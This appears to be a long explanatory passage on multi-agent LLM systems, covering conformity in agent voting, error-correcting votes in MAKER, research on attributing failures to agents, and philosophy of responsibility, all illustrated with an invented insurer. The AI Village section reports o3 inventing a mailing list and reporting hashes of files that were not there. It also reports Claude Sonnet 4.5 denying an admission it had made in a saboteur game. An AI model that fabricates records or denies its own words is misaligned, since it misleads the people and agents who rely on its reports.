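In a blind vote, each agent answers before seeing the others' answers, so it can't conform to a majority. But it also can't learn from those answers. Neither Hussain and Nielbo nor Soffer and colleagues compared blind and open voting directly.

Hussain and Nielbo tested prompts meant to make models less pliable. They measured resistance, or how often a model kept a right answer against wrong peers, and receptivity, or how often it gave up a wrong answer when the peers were right. All five prompts that demanded an immediate answer raised one measure and lowered the other. Reflection, a remedy from the early benchmark study *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points.

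By those figures, Reflection improves the final answers only if an agent that disagrees with the group is right about twice as often as the group is. But when competent agents have answered independently, one that disagrees with four others is far more likely to be the one that erred. Sticking to an answer against the majority is useful mainly when there is reason to doubt the majority, for instance because three of its four members copied the fourth.

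Asking the models to reason step by step before answering was the exception. In MMLU subjects where they could usually work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. Reasoning seems to help only when the agent has something to reason about, so an agent that receives only the number 40,000 and a policy limit probably won't benefit much.

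A dissenting agent also reduced conformity on MMLU in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, from 22.8% to 15.3%. However, the researchers had given the dissenter the right answer, and they attribute the drop to what it said, not to the break in unanimity. A deployer that knew which agent had the right answer wouldn't need a vote. The researchers also tested Devil's Advocate, an earlier remedy, and found the same trade-off as with the other prompts.

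Soffer and colleagues found that adding a correct dissenter could make a model more likely to conform to a wrong majority. They labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another one, with groups based on model family, on being human or AI, or simply on the names "Blue" and "Green". When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, conformity averaged 16.7%. Adding a correct dissenter from the same group left it almost unchanged at 16.4%, while a correct dissenter from the other group raised it to 21.4%.

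This complicates the case for mixing models. Models adopted the wrong answer only 6.9% of the time when their peers were labelled as a different model family, and only 4.2% of the time when the label was the meaningless word "Green". The answers were scripted and only the labels had changed, so the drop in conformity came from the labels. A model that discounts an outsider's wrong answer without checking it may well discount a right one too. The better reason for mixing models is that they may make different mistakes, and the evidence from Kim, Garg and colleagues suggests that this advantage is real but smaller than it looks.

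### The 93-person contact list

AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and internet access. In May 2025, AI Digest, which runs the project, gave the agents a goal they had helped to choose, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 worked on it throughout. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 replaced another agent about a week after the goal was set.

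According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Opus eventually tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk.

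The empty file probably did much to mislead the agents, because its name contained the right number and the word "export", which made it look like the remains of a real list. By then the agents had a message from o3 and a file from Sonnet, and they soon had their own notes too. These might pass for three sources, but they all came from one invention. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model summarised and that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported hashes, or digital fingerprints, of files that weren't there.

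Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as a state in which the share of agents relying on a false claim passes a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds. The agents' four days of searching seem to qualify. Using models from three companies didn't prevent this, because the problem wasn't a blind spot the models shared. Nothing suggests that Gemini or Claude would have invented the same list independently. AI Digest's explanation is that o3 made up more than the others did, while the others tended to take claims at face value and save them to memory. Four agents running different models are less likely to invent the same claim independently, but one invention is enough if the other agents accept it. The agents could have settled the matter by counting the entries in the file.

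One anecdote can't show how often this happens, and these models are long superseded. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar problem among later agents in the Village. When several agents converge on an interpretation, Kozobarich writes, "the convergence itself begins to feel like evidence." In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the agent that had first noticed the admission still apologised for spreading unverified information, and the group lost confidence in its own records.

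### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER completed all of them correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model even then.

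MAKER treats every move as a separate task. An agent receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps drawing answers, none of which can influence another, until one is three votes ahead of every other. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because preliminary tests had linked both faults to confused reasoning.

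Voting at every step can keep errors from accumulating along a chain. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins by a margin of k votes with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 99.86%. If a single answer is wrong once in a thousand times, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short answers, a vote with k = 3 fails about once in a billion steps. The system then solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time, whereas the same error rate without voting would produce roughly a thousand wrong moves.

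The formula also shows that voting can make results worse. If an agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote only 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require steps small enough that the correct answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. The puzzle had other advantages. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to devise one. Each move had one right answer under that strategy, so software could count votes by exact match. Every agent also received all the information it needed.

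Shared errors were also rare, even though all the votes came from a single model. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. Most mistakes were random slips that differ from one attempt to the next, which voting removes well. There were exceptions, including one step that took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced repeated errors more than it lowered the average error rate.

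MAKER's result doesn't conflict with the conformity experiments, because its agents voted without talking to one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical treatment of error correction among agents, makes a similar distinction. It describes MAKER as an example of its principles but excludes general debate between agents from its model, partly because debate messages are "sometimes confidently wrong."

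An insurer could use the method for part of its work. Reading the total on an invoice is a small step with one right answer, so several separate readings of the original document would catch most random slips. But if a smudged decimal point made the model misread the total every time, the readings would agree on the wrong number, and the insurer would need different evidence, such as the sum on the customer's claim form. Deciding whether a leak was sudden or gradual is harder to split into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early tests in which agents divided a task themselves, but the task was multiplying large numbers, where the right answer is not in dispute.

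## Finding which agent caused a failure

Checks and votes don't catch every mistake. Once the money has been paid, the insurer has to work out which agent to repair and at which step it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed the definition that many later studies use.

### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues call a mistaken step in a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving every earlier step unchanged, would make the run succeed. They write Z(τ) = 1 if the run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. The step is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, where τ′ is the corrected run. If a run contains several decisive errors, they name the earliest as the principal cause.

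Suppose the invented insurer receives another claim, for $40,000 of storm damage. The figure is right this time, but the policy covers storm damage only up to $6,000. The assessment agent misreads the limit as $60,000 and approves the full amount. In this version, the payment agent has instructions to compare every payment with the policy limit, but it skips the comparison and pays $40,000, which is $34,000 too much.

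Correcting either agent would have prevented the loss. If the assessment agent had read the limit correctly, it would have approved $6,000, and the payment agent would have paid that amount even without checking it. If the payment agent had made its comparison, it would have stopped the transfer. Both steps are decisive errors, and the assessment agent gets the blame because its step came first.

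This verdict depends on whether the steps after the corrected one also change. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which is ambiguous. If the later steps stayed as the log records them, the payment agent would send $40,000 regardless of what the assessment agent had approved. Correcting the assessment would then change nothing, and the payment agent's step would be the only decisive error.

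*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a clearer version, in which the investigator corrects one step and lets the rest of the run "unfold accordingly". The payment agent then responds to the corrected approval and pays $6,000, so the assessment agent is to blame again. But agents don't behave identically every time, so in this version the same correction may prevent the failure in one rerun and not in the next.

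Taken literally, "ensure correctness" also requires the investigator to repair any later mistakes. Suppose the intake agent had misspelled the customer's street, which harmed nobody. If the investigator corrected the spelling and then had both later agents act correctly, the payment would also be correct. The misspelling would then count as the earliest decisive error, and the intake agent would be blamed for an overpayment it did not cause. Zhang and colleagues can hardly intend this, but an investigator could blame any of three agents based on the same log, depending on how they read the clause.

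### Why the earliest step gets the blame

The preference for the earliest step is a convention. Zhang and colleagues introduce it for runs with several decisive errors, and they don't argue that the earliest error is the worst. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* follows the same protocol. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a language model to find critical errors, and its prompt instructs the model to prefer the earliest among similar candidates.

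The convention is practical because a fixed rule helps two investigators reach the same answer, and repairing an early mistake keeps bad input from reaching later agents. But the insurer might sensibly repair the payment agent first, because a working comparison with the policy limit would stop overpayments whatever their cause. The skipped comparison may also be the more common fault. The payment agent might skip it on every claim and cause no harm until the assessment agent misreads a limit. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors of this kind, which don't decide the outcome on their own and also occur in successful runs. An insurer that examines only failed claims would miss most of these errors.

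Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, failure isn't inevitable until that agent misses it. By this rule the payment agent is responsible for the lost $34,000, because its instructions were to compare the amount with the limit. Without those instructions, the assessment agent would be responsible. This seems closer to how a company would assign fault among its staff. It also means an agent instructed to check everything would be blamed for every agent's mistakes.

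A model can score badly if it follows the wrong convention for which step counts as the failure, even if it interprets the log correctly. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a test on failed airline tasks in which the reference answer was the step where the agent gave up, on average 87% of the way through. GPT-4o, acting as judge, looked for an early root cause instead. In 32 runs of at least six steps, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the reference step only 6 times. Always choosing the last step was more accurate. Explaining the convention to another model roughly doubled its accuracy, but always choosing the last step still did better.

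### The Who&When dataset

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first dataset for testing whether models can attribute failures. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled each system for a particular question, except for Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five specialist agents. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks for AI assistants.

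Three experts labelled the failures, naming one agent and one step for each. The work took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours. To judge a web-browsing agent, for instance, an expert had to visit the same websites and check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed these cases until they all agreed. Several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most serious mistake can be subjective.

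The researchers then gave the logs to language models in three ways: the whole log at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. On the long Magentic-One logs, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

### What newer models and fuller logs add

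Scores have risen a good deal since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reorganises the log before a model reads it. A program starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs and through details that recur in several steps, such as an unusual number. The model receives a brief outline of the whole run and detailed records of the linked steps, with very long passages shortened and repeated text replaced by references. In the insurer's case, the program would link the $40,000 payment to the approval that contained the same figure.

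*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When with ordinary prompts. Its percentages imply that the researchers used 63 of the short logs and 28 of the long ones, so each long log accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the score on long logs.

Other results come from different datasets. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs with complete records. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, which has 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for attribution and tested it on TracerTraj, a dataset with automatically generated labels.

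| Test | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
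| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained model | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Only the Who&When results are roughly comparable, but Luo and colleagues always told the model the right answer to the original task, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged results with and without it. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels. These differences probably can't explain the rise from 14% to 46% in accuracy at identifying the faulty step, but the gain in identifying the agent responsible is much smaller, about 16 points.

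How a model is given the log can matter more than which model it is. Given each of the 58 long logs whole, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in only 2. It found the right step in 21 with RAFFLES, a method that proposes a fault and then repeatedly tests the proposal. Luo and colleagues' method found it in 19, using about a fifth as many tokens as RAFFLES across the whole dataset.

The TracerTraj results are the least informative for the insurer, although they include the table's highest score for the step. Researchers created TracerTraj partly by planting faults in runs, and Jiang and colleagues' model had trained on faults of that kind. Without that training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54.3% and 32.7% on the same test. A failure with one planted cause is easier to attribute than one with several causes or none that stands out. Planting errors is still attractive because researchers know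 for certain where each one is. *CatchBench* (2026) describes the largest dataset built this way, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs.

TraceElephant's 30.3% also isn't comparable with Luo and colleagues' 46.2%, because the logs, the models and the rule for assigning blame all differ. TraceElephant is more useful for a comparison on its own logs, in which Chen and colleagues removed the inputs each agent had received and the description of the system. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. Removing only the agents' inputs accounted for most of the loss. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain only the agents' outputs, and judged that at least 21% lacked enough information for a reliable attribution.

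Being able to run the system again raised step accuracy further, from 30.3% to 33.3%, but raised agent accuracy by less than one point. Chen and colleagues' experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these gains may differ with newer models.

### Testing a diagnosis by running it again

Comparing a diagnosis with an agreed label shows only whether it matches somebody's judgement. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test diagnoses by acting on them. They had small models handle refunds, recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop, and kept 62 runs in which the model had failed consistently. Thirteen other models then read each failed run, and each proposed a replacement for the action at one step. A program tested each proposal five times by restoring the simulation to just before that step, making the replacement and letting the original model continue.

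An agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help, so Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent restarts from the same step with its original action. This correction matters because restarts from randomly chosen steps, with nothing repaired, succeeded 27.7% of the time. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over its placebo. None of the differences between models were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

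One failed run shows why a single label can mislead. The customer had never received a complete email about his compensation. Nine of the models rewrote the email, at step 43 of 44. The run then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once under the placebo. Three other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order it had missed. Two of these repairs worked three times out of five and the third worked once, while the placebo never worked. By the earliest-step convention, step 34 is probably the cause, but step 43 was the better place to intervene.

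Across all 62 runs, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favoured, but it ranked only eighth at repairing the failure. Canale and Soulis also report that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some labelled test sets. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its repair score fell from 45.2 points to 28.1. Each run had only one agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well models choose between agents.

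The insurer could replay the storm claim in a test copy of its system, as long as the copy behaves as the original did. Before each intervention, Canale and Soulis verified that the simulation reproduced every recorded observation exactly. This is harder in a real system because, for example, someone may have updated the policy database since the payment, and the assessment agent may then receive a different page. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, because investigators need to establish which reconstructed runs are faithful enough to use before they test what would have happened.

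### Degrees of responsibility

An error is either decisive or not, so this classification can't show that one agent contributed more than another. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead define an action's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that action. An action that isn't a cause has degree 0.

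Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner receives all 11 votes, no voter could have changed the result alone. Five others would have to switch sides first, making the count 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote is 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. The five voters on the losing side have degree 0.

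If three of the insurer's agents vote on an amount and all approve the wrong one, each has degree 1/2. If two approve it and one objects, the two that approved it each have degree 1. In the storm claim, the assessment agent and the payment agent both have degree 1, since either could have prevented the loss. The order in which they acted doesn't matter, which avoids the arbitrary preference for the earlier step. But the insurer couldn't use the degrees to divide $34,000, because they needn't add up to 1. They add up to 11/6 in the unanimous election and to 6 in the close one.

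The result also depends on how much detail the investigator has. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that includes which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has 0. In a model that leaves this out, both throws count as causes. Similarly, if two agents both tried to send the same payment, a log without exact times could lead an investigator to count both as causes.

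Chockler and Halpern use "blame" to mean the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected given what they knew. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person holding it has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern point out that moral blame involves more, including people's intentions and alternatives.

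Both definitions of responsibility so far treat each action's effect as certain. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, drop that assumption. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. They would have crashed only if both had failed to stop, so the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Neither car is responsible for that 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide between them.

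Mu and Najib divide the increase in risk between the two cars using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to the result over every order in which they could join. If the second car brakes, the first car's decision not to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If the second car doesn't brake, the same decision raises the risk from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. The first car's share is the average, 0.64. The second car's decision not to brake adds 0.08 if the first car brakes and 0.4 if it doesn't, so its share is 0.24. The first car has the larger share because its braking would have reduced the risk more.

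For the storm claim, if a careful assessment agent still misread 20% of such limits and a careful payment agent still missed 60% of overpayments, the same arithmetic would put the assessment agent's share at 0.64 out of 0.88, or about 73%. The agents' shares do add up to 100%, so the insurer could use them to divide a repair budget.

The calculation first requires the probabilities. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates them by rerunning a step many times and measuring how the outcomes shift, and it estimates Shapley shares for steps that interact. Its validation used synthetic cases with known causes, which are quite different from those in a real claims system. Mu and Najib also assume that the other agents would have done their best to prevent the harm. This is generous, because agents in an error cascade tend to build on whatever they receive. The calculation also grows quickly with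 the number of agents. Four agents form 16 possible groups and twenty form more than a million, so a large system would need estimates from a sample.

### Missing records, unreadable records and harm without a decisive step

An investigator may be unable to attribute a failure to one agent because the record is missing, because it is too hard to read, or because no single step decided the outcome. Better tools help much more with some of these problems than with others.

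Suppose the insurer had stored only what its agents wrote. The log would contain the assessment agent's statement that the limit was $60,000, but not the text the agent had received. The investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had misread a clear figure or correctly read one that the policy-lookup agent had garbled. Analysis tools can't recover an input that wasn't stored. Chen and colleagues restored the missing inputs of one Who&When case by rerunning the original system, but a rerun shows what an agent might have received, which can differ from what it did receive. The deployer therefore has to decide what to store before a failure happens.

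A complete record can still be too long or tangled to read in a reasonable time, and better tools help most in these cases. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid three experts to examine 289 failed runs. Each expert needed about 31 minutes for a long log and 14 minutes for a short one. A tool that finds the exact step less than half the time can't replace experts, but it can suggest where to start reading. On LongRCA's very long logs, Luo and colleagues' method came within five steps of the labelled error about a third of the time.

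Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open-weight models as they processed the logs. When asked directly, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the step that caused the failure in at most 14% of the short logs, whereas the classifier identified it in 48%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. But the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may partly have learned patterns in the labels.

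Harm can occur without a decisive step. Suppose the intake, policy-lookup and assessment agents each add a 5% safety margin to a repair estimate, which is reasonable by itself, and the insurer treats any overpayment above $500 as a failure. A $9,000 repair becomes a payment of about $10,419. Removing one margin still leaves an overpayment of about $922, so no step is a decisive error. Removing two reduces the overpayment to $450. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, k is 1 and each agent has degree of responsibility 1/2.

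It is unclear how often no single agent is at fault. The annotators of Who&When had to name one agent for every failure, so the dataset can't be used to measure this. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any of the thirteen models. Perhaps no single action could have repaired them, or perhaps every model missed one that would have worked.

In and colleagues let their experts mark as many steps as they liked. All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an attempt to write code. In and colleagues argue that many failures have several plausible causes and that models look worse than they are when a test accepts only one. That is probably right, but some of the disagreement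 may reflect how strict each expert was. Chen and colleagues' annotators followed a fixed rule and could see the agents' inputs, and they agreed considerably more often before any discussion. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

When a failure has no single decisive step, better tools can't find one, but replay can show that no single correction would have helped. In the case of the safety margins, the insurer should change its instructions, which tell three agents to add a margin without telling any of them about the others. A tool designed to name one agent would direct the insurer away from that fix. If the agents belonged to a repairer, a broker and the insurer, there might be no company that could see all three sets of instructions. Reid and colleagues warn of such failures, which arise between organisations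 and can't be addressed by any single organisation's controls.

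## Which people should answer for what agents do

Once the insurer knows that its intake agent misread the invoice, it still has to decide which people should answer for the missing $36,000. The law has its own rules for this, but answering the moral question requires a few more facts about the invented case.

| Party | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Its model sometimes misreads numbers, but not that this insurer pays without a check | The model, and the error rates and warnings it publishes |
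| Insurer's designers | The assessment agent never receives the invoice | The agents' instructions and the contents of each handoff |
| Claims manager | Payments go out before she looks at them | She can open any claim or stop any agent, but can't set a payment cap |
| Head of operations | Agents make mistakes, and nobody approves payments | The payment cap, the staffing and the launch date |

### Many hands

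So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thompson defended personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted freely and knowingly. He rejected the usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation.

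Much of the argument is about excuses, which Thompson (2017) examines in *Designing Responsibility* using disasters such as oil spills. The insurer's vendor might say any competitor's model would have misread the invoice too. Thompson rejects this kind of excuse because every competitor could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. The designers might say they never foresaw an invoice like this one. Thompson holds people responsible if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. The head of operations might say he had no choice because rival insurers were automating their claims. Thompson takes "I had no choice" to mean that all the options were unattractive, which limits what a person is responsible for but doesn't remove all responsibility. Perhaps the head of operations had to use agents, but he could still have capped the payments they made.

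Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. The insurer's loss of $36,000 has many causes, but describing the outcome as "no step compared the payment with the sum the customer asked for" leads fairly directly to the designers and to whoever approved their design.

He accepts that this approach has a limit, because the harm can be out of proportion to anything individuals did wrong. If the agents repeated the error on a thousand claims, the insurer would lose $36 million, but the designers' omission would be the same one that cost $36,000.

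### When the nearest person takes the blame

The claims manager is the easiest person to blame, since she could have opened the file. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person operating an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having had little control over them, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

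If the agents pay 600 claims in an eight-hour day, the manager has 48 seconds for each. She could have opened any one of them, but she did not have time to examine them all, so missing this one was bad luck and she should not be blamed for it.

She should still answer for her silence if she had noticed a similar overpayment the week before and told nobody, but not for the missing cap, which she had no power to set. Thompson describes a related failure, in which people "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences. The head of operations could be an example if he apologized publicly and nothing else happened to him.

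### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea of a gap in responsibility that only new technology creates. Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.

An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the consequences, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. A machine that learns during use disrupts this division of responsibility, because the manufacturer can't describe its future behaviour in a manual.

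Matthias describes a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this delay. It might know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, but Matthias thinks that statistic can't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't rule out errors. He adds that human supervision of these machines is often impossible, in principle or for economic reasons, and that society can't do without them. If nobody has enough control, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

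Matthias's argument only partly fits the insurer's case. A language model usually doesn't keep learning while it handles claims, although an agent with a memory comes closer to what he had in mind. Even so, nobody could have predicted that the intake agent would misread this invoice.

The premise about supervision is much weaker here. The insurer could have had a person approve every payment above $10,000 but decided not to pay for it. Matthias counts "economic reasons" as a kind of impossibility, but someone at the insurer weighed the cost and can explain the decision.

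### Answering for the decision to deploy

Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists or that it matters. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarizes Peter Königs as questioning whether such gaps are a real problem, and Daniel Tigard as proposing a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong.

The sceptics' best argument rests on what the head of operations knew before the error. He knew that agents misread some invoices and that nobody could tell in advance which ones, but he still let them pay claims up to the policy limit. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying that nobody could have predicted which child it would bite. In the same way, the unpredictability of the agents' errors was a reason for the head of operations to be cautious when he decided to launch them.

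Matthias anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he grants that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

Both sides can therefore agree that somebody answers for deploying the system, but they disagree about how much that responsibility covers. Suppose two insurers launch identical agents after identical tests, and only one receives the invoice that leads to an overpayment. On Matthias's view, the two heads of operations could answer equally for the launch, but nobody would answer for the overpayment. A sceptic can reply that whoever accepted the risk also answers for the resulting loss. The sceptic then has to explain why two people who made the same decision should answer for different things. This is an old problem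 about moral luck and has little to do with AI.

They also disagree about errors that occur even though the agents were launched with reasonable care. Suppose the insurer had tested its agents thoroughly and capped their payments, and a small error still got through. A sceptic can call that an accident and let the insurer pay for it out of its reserves. Matthias describes a similar case, in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. But he thinks such cases will become more common as machines take on more work, and that this threatens the whole practice of holding people responsible.

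The sceptics seem right about the $40,000 payment, because a cap was available and nobody set it. Matthias's argument is stronger when the deployer has taken every reasonable precaution.

Some of the dispute also comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Even if nobody at the insurer is culpable, somebody can still owe the customer and the regulator an explanation, and somebody can have the job of preventing further errors.

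### When a group decision leaves nobody responsible

People can create responsibility gaps without any machines. Braham and van Hees (2018) hold in *Voids or Fragmentation* that a person is responsible for an outcome if they could act as a moral agent, their conduct helped to cause it, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody meets all three conditions.

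In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither place is the better guess, so neither friend is responsible for the missed meeting.

The insurer could have a void like this if one team had the intake agent write amounts in cents and another had the assessment agent read them as dollars. Both conventions are sensible, and neither team would know which one the other had chosen. But the friends could have phoned each other, and the teams could have agreed on a unit, so the void exists only if the analysis starts after they failed to talk.

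Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, there are only two ways to rule out voids. Either one person can force any outcome, or responsibility fragments, meaning that different people answer for different features of the same outcome. A company should probably accept some fragmentation. The insurer's designers would answer for the assessment agent having no invoice, and the head of operations would answer for the missing cap. The customer might then get only two partial explanations.

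### How the order of decisions matters

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test. A person is responsible for a bad outcome only if they had an action that would have guaranteed its prevention, whatever anyone else did. Participants act once each, in a fixed order, and know what the earlier ones did. There is a gap if a bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible, and diffusion if more than one participant can be responsible for it. (The participants can include AI agents, but Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for an AI agent's actions should, for now, pass to its owners and manufacturers.)

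Their definitions fit the insurer's missing payment cap quite neatly. Suppose the claims manager acts first and the head of operations second:

| Who can impose a cap | What happened | Who is responsible for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Either of them alone | Neither did | Both (diffusion) |
| Only the head of operations | He didn't | Head of operations |
| Both must agree | She proposed it and he refused | Head of operations |
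| Both must agree | She never proposed it | Nobody (gap) |

In the last case, the manager couldn't have guaranteed a cap because the head of operations might have refused, and he couldn't have imposed one because she hadn't proposed it. Jiang and Naumov's own example is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, both a board and the governor must support a petition. If the board turns down an innocent prisoner, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's life either.

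It seems odd to say that the board isn't responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a way to say that it is. Someone has second-order responsibility if they could have guaranteed that there would be no responsibility gap. If the claims manager had proposed the cap, the head of operations would have been responsible for refusing it. The claims manager is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody else is. Jiang and Naumov prove that when participants each act once, in order, at least one is responsible at some level, and the number of levels needed never exceeds the number of participants.

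Changing the order of decisions can sometimes close a gap in responsibility. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men who must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If all three choose their costumes at the same time, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. An approver who sees both the invoice and the proposed payment and can refuse to pay would be in a similar position. But changing the order doesn't help with clemency, where either party can block a good result.

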